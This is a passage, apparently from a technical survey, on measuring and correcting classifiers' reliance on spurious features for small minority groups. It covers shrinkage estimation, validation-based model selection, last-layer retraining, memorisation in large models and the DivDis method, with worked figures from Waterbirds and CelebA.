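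The second is to smooth the groups' estimates towards one another. In the Fay–Herriot model, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the estimate for group *i* from its own data, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the sampling variance of that estimate, and θ<sub>i</sub> is the true accuracy:

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_i, d_i), \qquad \theta_i = x_i^\top \beta + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* describes the group, β is shared by all groups, and σ² is the variance of the true accuracies around the value that the description predicts. The smoothed estimate is

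$$\gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\, x_i^\top \beta, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

A group with many examples keeps nearly its own estimate, and a small group moves towards the prediction.

The model makes two assumptions that, as Kawano and colleagues point out, matter most in the smallest groups. It assumes that each group's estimate is roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when a group has only a few yes-or-no outcomes. It also usually treats the sampling variance *d<sub>i</sub>* as known. If a network gets two of two examples right, the usual variance formula gives *d<sub>i</sub>* = 0, and the model would treat the 100% estimate as exact.

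Smoothing links the groups by assuming that their true accuracies scatter around a common prediction, but a shortcut makes the minority group an exception. Suppose the prediction for every group is 90%, σ is ten points, and the network gets six of eight minority examples right. Then γ is 0.30 and the smoothed estimate is 85.5%. If the true accuracy is 75%, smoothing has hidden most of the drop. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) predicts the same kind of bias in clinical trials, where it is larger for subgroups that respond to a treatment differently from the whole population.

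Regression across combinations of attributes can have a similar effect. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, which testers often exclude or merge with others. But the regression must allow for the shortcut. In CelebA, the ERM network scored 89.1% on blond women, 95.1% on other women and 99.3% on men who are not blond. A regression with only separate effects for hair colour and gender, fitted to these three groups, would predict 93.3% for blond men. The actual figure is 47.2%, because the drop comes from the combination of being blond and male.

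Smoothing therefore works better for evaluations with many comparable groups. Kawano and colleagues describe one benchmark with 34 task types and a collection of rated conversations with 63 groups. Waterbirds has four groups, two of them minorities, which is too few to learn how minority groups usually vary.

They also recommend a probability sample, in which every example has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a simulation, they sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the bias persisted, while the intervals narrowed and missed the true value more often.

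An error set, collected by searching through a similar model's mistakes, is not a probability sample of the minority group. Suppose the tested model's true accuracy on the group is 75%, and the search finds images it misclassifies at twice the rate of images it classifies correctly. Its measured accuracy would be 60%, and collecting more examples the same way would not correct the bias.

### Choosing settings with a validation set

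Developers use validation examples mainly to rank models, which takes fewer examples than measuring their accuracy precisely. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 60% on a minority group, and a developer picks the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. If the models' errors are independent, the developer picks the better one 66% of the time with two minority examples, about 80% with seven and about 92% with twenty.

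The criterion used for tuning can matter more than the training method. Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The methods were Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO, which keeps training on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

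| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

An ERM network tuned on worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods did worse than this when tuned on average accuracy. According to Liu and colleagues, tuning on the average typically favours weaker regularisation and longer training. None of these methods needs group labels for training, but their good results depend on having them in the validation set.

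A fairly small validation set was enough for Just Train Twice. The researchers reduced it in steps and chose the settings again each time.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| all | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| one fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| one tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| one twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

According to the original table's caption, the drop at one twentieth occurs on CelebA, but in the table's numbers it occurs on Waterbirds. The text supports the numbers, since it reports good results with as few as 119 examples on Waterbirds (one tenth of the set) and 993 on CelebA (one twentieth).

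One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set contains about 13 waterbirds on land, and one twentieth contains about seven. If blond men are as common in CelebA's validation set as in its training set, one twentieth contains about nine. So the method still worked on CelebA with about nine examples of the smallest group and failed on Waterbirds with about seven. Chance affects which examples remain, and the Waterbirds result was nearly three points better with one tenth of the validation set than with one fifth, so these counts don't establish a general threshold.

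### Model selection without group labels

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, try to do without group labels even in validation. Their method, EVaLS, starts from a finished ERM network and divides the validation set at random into two parts. It then works as follows:

1. In the first part, find the *k* examples with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest loss in each class. The high-loss examples contain more of the minority, and the low-loss ones more of the majority.
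2. Retrain only the network's last layer on these examples.
3. Use Environment Inference to divide the second part into two environments, and divide each environment by label.
4. Try different values of *k* and other settings, and keep the network with the highest accuracy on the worst of these subsets.

The minority only has to be more common in one inferred environment than in the other, so the environments don't have to match the true groups. On the data sets with spurious correlations, the minority's share of a class differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average.

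The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs. The middle column shows the same method when its settings are chosen using true group labels.

| Data set | ERM | True groups for selection | Inferred environments for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 88.4 ± 3.1% |
| CelebA | 47.4 ± 2.3% | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 85.3 ± 0.4% |
| UrbanCars | 18.7 ± 2.0% | 83.5 ± 1.7% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |

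On these tasks, inferred environments worked almost as well as true groups for selection, although the Waterbirds result varied much more between runs. Inferred environments can be the better choice when a developer knows only one of two shortcuts. In another test, where only one of two spurious features was labelled, EVaLS did better than the version that used the available labels.

The approach fails when the minority's share of a class differs too little between the inferred environments. On CivilComments, the minority's share of the toxic class differed by only 0.8 percentage points, and on MultiNLI the differences in two of the three classes were 1.1 and 1.9 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore consider these tasks outside the method's scope. Someone who doesn't know the groups can't calculate these differences, so they can't check whether the method applies.

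They also warn that EVaLS may struggle with small data sets. If a class has 100 validation images and only two belong to the minority, an environment in which the minority's share is 29 points higher can contain at most about seven images, so its accuracy would be nearly as uncertain as the minority group's.

Le and colleagues also avoid group labels, by clustering a trained network's internal representations and then removing about half of its parameters so that the remaining network groups images by class instead of by spurious feature. They used eight clusters in every experiment. Worst-group accuracy was 89.7% on CelebA, close to the accuracy of methods that use group labels. On Waterbirds it was 82.5%, compared with 91.6% for SPARE, which needs group labels to choose its settings.

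### Correction with eight training images per minority group

Most of the results so far come from data with dozens or hundreds of minority examples. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested what happens with far fewer. They built data sets of 1,000 images from four sources:

- Squares contains artificial images with a small square. The label depends on the brightness of the square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
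- CelebA Smiling contains the faces with added watermarks described earlier.
- CelebA Blond is a smaller version of the CelebA hair-colour task.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without cancer. Two hospitals produced them with different colour tints, which serve as the spurious feature.

In the symmetric version of each data set, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of each class, so the four groups contain 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly divided and the other is skewed, which leaves a single minority group of 10 images. The researchers used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each minority group had eight training and two validation images.

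They added Follicles, a real dataset of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, without changing its proportions. The label is the follicle's stage of growth, and the spurious feature is its size. The smallest group has 93 training images.

The test sets for the other data were much larger; the one for Smiling has 4,850 images in each group. Results on them showed how misleading validation accuracy was. On symmetric Squares, an ERM network classified 195 of the 200 validation images correctly (97.5%) but got all four minority images wrong. Its accuracy on the balanced test set was 51.1%.

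The researchers then applied five correction methods to the same trained networks:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equally large groups.
- Group DRO continues training with more weight on groups that have a high loss.
- P-ClArC looks for the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC looks for the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
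- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images labelled by a teacher, as in the experiments with rare classes described earlier.

The first four need group labels. The next table shows average group accuracy on the test sets when these methods received the true labels.

| Data set | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
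| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
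| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine data sets. It raised average accuracy across all nine from 64.7% to 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 68.8% for DFR. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average group accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers inspected the edited images but could not find the cause.

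DFR was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its developers recommend retraining on data the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training images, which the network had mostly memorised.

Some of the smaller differences in worst-group accuracy mean little, even though the test sets were large. The smallest test group in CelebA Blond has 165 photographs. On the symmetric version, the uncorrected network classified 63 of them correctly (38.2%), DFR 59 (35.8%) and group DRO 65 (39.4%). The 95% interval for the uncorrected network's accuracy runs from about 31% to 46%.

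### Group labels inferred from relevance maps

Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). This method computes a relevance map for each image, showing how much each part of the image or each internal feature contributed to the network's answer. It then clusters similar maps, and a person decides which clusters reflect the spurious feature.

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. On symmetric Squares, only three of its 1,000 labels were wrong. On symmetric Smiling, where each minority group had ten images, it assigned 30 images to one group, six of them correctly, and 12 to the other, seven of them correctly.

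The method sometimes grouped images by patterns other than the spurious feature, such as a black bar that appeared in a few Camelyon17 images and the background colour in CelebA Blond. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew most clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have obtained the same labels.

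The next table compares average group accuracy with true labels (first figure) and inferred labels (second figure).

| Data set | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1% | 61.3 → 64.2% | 78.6 → 76.1% | 79.6 → 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8% | 77.1 → 76.8% | 85.2 → 76.2% | 92.4 → 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0% | 56.3 → 59.6% | 65.9 → 64.6% | 68.7 → 57.0% |
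| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5% | 81.0 → 77.0% | 81.5 → 76.5% | 75.1 → 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1% | 79.2 → 73.5% | 76.6 → 78.3% | 79.8 → 68.8% |

Inferred labels lowered accuracy in 14 of the 20 cases, as expected, but raised it in five. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with inferred labels, even though they were almost identical to the true ones and slightly worse. Label quality can't explain this gain. More likely, the researchers happened to select a better network.

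### Selection with two validation images

For the four methods with group labels, Delzer and Bender kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. With two images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One of those images changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points, which is more than most of the differences between methods.

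Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings on a symmetric data set, and every one produces a network with a true accuracy of 40% on both minority groups. Each network has a 2.6% chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If the results are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one does, and the developer would then believe the correction had worked. Related settings produce similar networks, so the real risk is lower, but the validation set can't rule out this mistake.

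In three of the experiments, validation accuracy was an unreliable guide to the best layer or network. P-ClArC requires choosing a layer at which to remove the spurious feature. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On symmetric Smiling with inferred labels, the selected RR-ClArC network scored 57.0%, although the candidate ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best network found with true labels. On Follicles with inferred labels, choosing by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random.

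DFR and group DRO have few settings to tune, so they offered fewer chances to select a network that scored well by luck. CFKD set the length of training by the share of edited images on which the teacher agreed that the class had changed, not by average group accuracy.

The teacher, standing in for a human expert, was again a network trained on balanced data. This qualifies CFKD's lead, because the other methods had only ten labelled images in each minority group. The comparison estimates what a reliable expert could add, if experts can judge the edited images as well as this network did.

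The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Sidney Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper on CFKD, and both researchers co-authored a 2025 paper on the method. They do report that CFKD failed on Camelyon17 and requires a lot of computation, but no independent team has yet confirmed the ranking in this comparison. The tables also give a single figure for each method and data set, without intervals, and all the networks have the same architecture.

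The failure of model selection is better supported than the ranking, because it appears in several methods and data sets and is directly visible on the large test sets. A developer with only 1,000 images would have no such test set. Moving all ten minority images into validation would make selection somewhat more reliable but leave none for training. With new or edited minority examples, the developer would not have to choose between validation and training.

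## Minority examples that the model has memorised

Using the same scarce minority examples for training and testing can hide a shortcut, because a large network can learn the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions. In Waterbirds, it could classify birds by their background and memorise the 240 training images where that fails, perhaps by details such as a branch or a patch of reflected light. It would then classify every training image correctly but still fail on new minority images.

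### Model size and worst-group accuracy

Enlarging a network beyond the size needed to fit all its training data often improves its average accuracy on new data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this also improves accuracy on minority groups. They knew the group of every training example and weighted each example by one over its group's share of the data, so that all groups counted equally.

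For CelebA, they varied the width of a neural network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took image descriptions from a fixed network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those combinations. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Task | Model | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | smallest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
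| CelebA | networks that fit every training image | 100% | falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | models that fit every training image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Larger models had better average accuracy on both tasks but did worse on new images of blond men and of waterbirds on land, even though they had classified every training image in these groups correctly. Ranking the models by training accuracy therefore gave the wrong order for the groups that mattered most.

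### Which solution costs less to fit

A large model could also learn the core feature and memorise the examples for which that feature predicts the wrong label. To find out why it doesn't, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Each feature consisted of 100 noisy numbers, with a noise variance of 100 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious one.

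Averaging the 100 core numbers gives the right label 84.1% of the time, so a model that used only the core feature would have to memorise about 476 examples. A model that used only the spurious feature would have to memorise just the 300 minority examples, because that feature is almost always readable.

Worst-group accuracy in this simulation peaked at 71.5% with a small model and levelled off at about 45% with the largest ones. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model did best in the worst group too. Large models also did best in the worst group when all the groups were the same size, which would leave 1,500 exceptions to the spurious feature.

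They then proved a version of this argument for a linear model with weights *w*. Every example has one core number, one spurious number and a long list of random noise values. The noise lists of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can correct one example's score without affecting the others by adding a multiple of that example's noise list to *w*. This is what memorising an example means here, and each memorised example makes the weights larger.

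Among all the solutions that fit every training example, logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the direction of the one with the smallest weights. With *n* training examples, of which *n*<sub>min</sub> belong to minority groups, the cost of the two pure strategies is

$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \;\text{ (spurious only)}, \qquad \|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \;\text{ (core only)}$$

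where the γs are constants and σ²<sub>noise</sub> sets the size of the noise lists. The cost of using the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, but the cost of using a noisy core feature grows with the whole data set. If minority examples are rare enough, the shortcut is cheaper.

The full theorem covers models that mix the two features. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently large model has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third, while a model without the noise lists can exceed three quarters. These conditions are extreme, because at most one example in 2,001 may belong to a minority group and there must be at least 100 such examples, so the training set must contain more than 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, one image in 20 belongs to a minority group. The theorem supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't predict when it will appear in real data.

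### Upweighting and subsampling

With the group weights, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The extra weight matters while the network still gets the image wrong. Once the network has memorised the image and gives the correct label a probability of 99.99%, the loss is 0.0001, and 62 times that is only about 0.006. In the linear model, training with and without the weights eventually leads to the same classifier.

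A large model can make upweighting useless by memorising the minority examples, although upweighting doesn't create this problem. The small models couldn't memorise these examples, so they had to learn something that also worked for other minority examples. Strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, has a similar effect. Just Train Twice also relies on upweighting, and it did much worse when its settings were chosen by average accuracy, possibly because that criterion favours weak regularisation and long training.

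Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Half of the remaining examples contradict the spurious feature, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise many of them. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images, and a large network trained on them reached 84.9% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 74.4% for the small network trained on all the images with weights. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

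### Later findings

In 2020, these results suggested that developers had to choose between a large model and using all their data, but later work complicates this conclusion. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried networks with 50 to 152 layers on Waterbirds and found that the larger ones did no better, but they attribute shortcut learning more to the training objective than to model size.

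In ordinary training, once the network has learned the shortcut, the majority examples have a loss close to zero and little further effect on the parameters. The network then fits the minority examples one by one. Li and colleagues observed part of this process on CivilComments, where the majority's effect on the parameters soon vanished, while the minority's started high and faded later.

A generative classifier instead learns how likely an input is for each label, *p*(*x* | *y*), and chooses the label with the highest *p*(*x* | *y*)*p*(*y*). To do this, it has to account for the bird as well as the water. Majority and minority examples had similar effects on the model's parameters throughout training.

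On Waterbirds, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ERM. None of the models was pretrained on other images, which helps explain why ERM did so much worse here than in most Waterbirds studies. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On CelebA, the generative classifier scored 69.4%, and ordinary training with balanced classes scored 68.9%. On CivilComments, it had the best worst-group accuracy (61.4%), but its accuracy on data like the training data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. The researchers also say that running these classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation.

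The two difficulty scores that Fazla and Hashemi introduced in June 2026, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature, are substitutes for a memorisation score, which measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. Each is the example's average loss over the whole of training:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f_t(x), y\big)$$

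Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the network after epoch *t*. Suppose an example has a loss of 2 until the network fits it and 0 afterwards. In a run of 50 epochs, an example fitted after two epochs scores 0.08, and one fitted after 40 scores 1.6. Both have a final loss of zero, so telling them apart by loss requires the training history.

The core-feature scores of the 100 highest-scoring images closely matched those from a network trained on birds without backgrounds (cosine similarity 0.918, where 1 is perfect agreement). On coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 99.5% of the time, training on a selected tenth of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 56.6% for training on all of it with balanced classes. As with subsampling, the choice of examples mattered more than their number. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

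### Early stopping and held-out scores

The simplest precaution is to stop training before the network has memorised the minority examples. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy stayed close to 100% on the training data but became unstable on the validation data after about 100 epochs. This instability was not visible in the training accuracy, so the developer needs some held-out minority examples to decide when to stop. Early stopping only limits the contamination, because the network has still trained on the minority examples in the training set.

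Scoring each example with a model that was not trained on it avoids the memorisation problem. In cross-validation, the developer splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five networks, each on four of them. Each network then scores the part it did not train on. With the 56 waterbirds on land, each network trains on about 45 and scores about 11, so all 56 get scored. Near-duplicates, such as several X-rays of one patient, have to stay in the same part. The pooled accuracy describes the five networks, each trained on 80% of the data, rather than the finished one.

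A high held-out loss may mean that the example belongs to a minority, or that its label is wrong. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, try to separate these cases by comparing networks that trained on an example with networks that did not:

$$\hat{b}(x) = \mathbb{E}_k\,\big|\,\bar{p}_{\text{in}}(x) - p_{\text{out},k}(x)\,\big|$$

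Here *p̄*<sub>in</sub> is the combined prediction of the networks that trained on the example, and *p*<sub>out,k</sub> is the prediction of network *k*, which did not. Suppose networks that trained on a particular waterbird in a forest give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.2, a gap of 0.7. For a landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird", well-regularised networks might give 0.1 and 0.05, a gap of 0.05. But if the networks that trained on it have memorised the wrong label and give it 0.99, the gap is 0.94, and the mistake looks like a minority example. The method therefore also needs early stopping.

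The researchers used this gap to decide which examples from an unlabelled pool to label next. In census data, the rare groups were women and non-white people with high incomes. Using the gap to identify minority examples, they collected 83.9% of the available rare-group examples, compared with 77.1% using the training error. The gap was less reliable for deciding which examples to upweight. On randomly collected data, it gave a lower mean of overall and worst-group accuracy than the training error for the census task (69.2% against 70.6%), but a higher one for toxic comments (77.6% against 75.8%).

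### Retraining the last layer

Held-out minority examples can also correct a network. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the network's internal description of an input by a list of weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only this layer. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

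1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the network's descriptions of these balanced examples, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

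The next table compares worst-group accuracies. Unlike group DRO, DFR needs group labels only for the validation set.

| Data set | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues independently developed a similar method that divides the training set itself. In one Waterbirds experiment, they trained the network on 70% of the data and retrained its last layer with group DRO on the other 30%, which would contain about 17 waterbirds on land. Both teams report that retraining the last layer works much better on examples the network has not seen. The network's description of a memorised image may include the details it used to memorise that image, and a new last layer can use them again. In a two-dimensional plot of the descriptions,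 minority images looked better separated from the majority when the network had not trained on them, although such plots can distort distances.

### What the network had learned

DFR changes only the last layer, so its success means that the descriptions already contained the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The original last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also supported this with a direct test in which they put the birds on plain grey. An ERM network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 91.9% and 94.7%.

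These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so their knowledge of birds may have come from there. To test this, the researchers also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed the spurious feature, a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the spurious half.

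The original network may not have used the information even though it was present, so these results don't weaken the evidence of a shortcut from its errors on new minority examples. Poor performance after DFR also doesn't prove that the network never learned the core feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and found significant improvements on several benchmarks.

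Retraining only the last layer can also have a limited effect on which features a network uses. On images whose shape and texture conflict, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### Why the smallest group limits the correction

The balanced set can contain only as many examples per group as the smallest group has. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, more than twice the number of waterbirds on land in the training set. The balanced set therefore has 532 images, which is few for a network that represents each image with 2,048 numbers. If the validation set were as skewed as the training set, it would contain about 13 waterbirds on land, and the balanced set would have only 52 images. The ten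 repeated draws would add variety from the larger groups, but each draw would use the same 13 images of waterbirds on land.

With so few images, many weightings fit them perfectly, and some rely on accidental details, so the new last layer can memorise the minority examples as the old one did. This adds to the difficulty DFR had in the 2026 study with eight training images per minority group, where it had to reuse images the network had already seen.

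### When a handful of examples is enough

A few examples can still teach a network to recognise a rare group if that group is very different from the rest. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 simulated points in two classes. Each class has one large cluster and one cluster of fewer than five points, set apart from the large ones. They trained networks to predict the class and, as an extra task, whether a point belonged to a rare group. They call this introspective training, and here they used the true group labels.

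The boundary between the classes was almost the same as with ordinary training. But the networks' internal representations distinguished the tiny clusters from the large ones, and the networks were more uncertain in regions with no training data. Networks with ordinary training were confident along the whole boundary, even in those regions.

The accompanying theorem shows why separation matters. Let *o*(*x*) be how much more likely a point *x* is in the rare groups than in the rest. For a network that has learned the extra task perfectly, the distance between its descriptions *h* of two points satisfies

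$$\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \ge \frac{1}{\|\beta_b\|} \left|\log \frac{o(x_1)}{o(x_2)}\right|$$

where β<sub>b</sub> contains the weights for the extra task. Suppose a rare group and a common one both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are *D* apart. For two points at the centres, the logarithm equals *D*². It is 36 for groups six standard deviations apart, but only 0.25 for groups half a standard deviation apart. In the latter case, the theorem guarantees almost no separation.

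Learning the extra task from a handful of points is also harder when the groups overlap. The average of four points typically misses the true centre by half a standard deviation. That error hardly matters when the groups are six standard deviations apart, but when they are only half a standard deviation apart, it is as large as the distance between them. The error also grows with the number of measurements per point, reaching about five standard deviations with 100 independent measurements. A network can still label all four points correctly in training, but it may do so by memorising them, in which case it will not recognise new points from the same group.

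## Data with no minority examples

All the corrections described so far need at least a few minority examples. There are none under complete correlation, where the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example. Removing the 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set creates this situation.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| landbird | 3,498 | 0 |
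| waterbird | 0 | 1,057 |

Four simple rules fit the two filled cells perfectly and differ only in the empty ones.

| The rule answers "waterbird" if | Filled cells | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bird is a waterbird | 100% | right | right |
| the background is water | 100% | wrong | wrong |
| both are true | 100% | right | wrong |
| at least one is true | 100% | wrong | right |

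A validation or test set from the same source has the same two empty cells, so all four rules would score 100% on it too. In the earlier coloured-digits example, the rules for shape and colour had different accuracies, although one could not tell from the data which feature was core. Here all four rules have the same accuracy, even though three of them have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

A developer who knows that the background is spurious still can't correct for it by reweighting, because there are no minority images to give more weight to. The network will tend to learn whichever feature is easier. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained a network with ERM on this version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 7.0%.

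### Training several rules and choosing one

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, learns more than one rule and chooses between them later. It needs a second, unlabelled set of images from the setting where people will use the model.

1. Build a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads. The default is two.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the labelled images.
3. At the same time, penalise the heads if their answers on the unlabelled images depend on one another.
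4. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\, p(\hat{y}_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

where *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the answer of head *f<sub>i</sub>*. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix *p*(*y*). Without it, a head could call every unlabelled image a landbird, which would make its answers independent of any other head's.

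The penalty is on dependence rather than agreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled images would still be using the same feature. Suppose the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabelled set. Two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of 0.69. A head that uses the bird and one that uses the background have a mutual information of zero, the lowest of any pair of the four rules. The rules "both are true" and "at least one is true" have the next lowest, 0.085, but they classify 25% and 75% of the images as waterbirds, so the third term penalises them if *p*(*y*) is even.

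### Results and the number of labels

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA. Their CelebA tasks use four new pairs of attributes instead of hair colour and gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy. DivDis uses two heads and 16 labels.

| Data set | Label | Spurious feature | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
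| CelebA | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | attractive | smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | heavy makeup | big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis did much better than ERM on four of the five tasks but worse on wavy hair, where ERM already scored fairly high. Choosing between two independently trained networks gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, probably because both had learned the background.

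Few labels are needed because only images on which the heads disagree are labelled. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right on each of these images. If the better head is right on 80% of them, a single label identifies it 80% of the time, and 16 labels identify it more than 99% of the time. Labelling randomly chosen images is less efficient because the heads agree on many of them.

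With four labels, DivDis did better than both DFR and ordinary training with added labelled minority images, each of which had 128 labels. However, this comparison counts only labels, and DivDis also had the unlabelled images.

### The missing combinations must be in the unlabelled data

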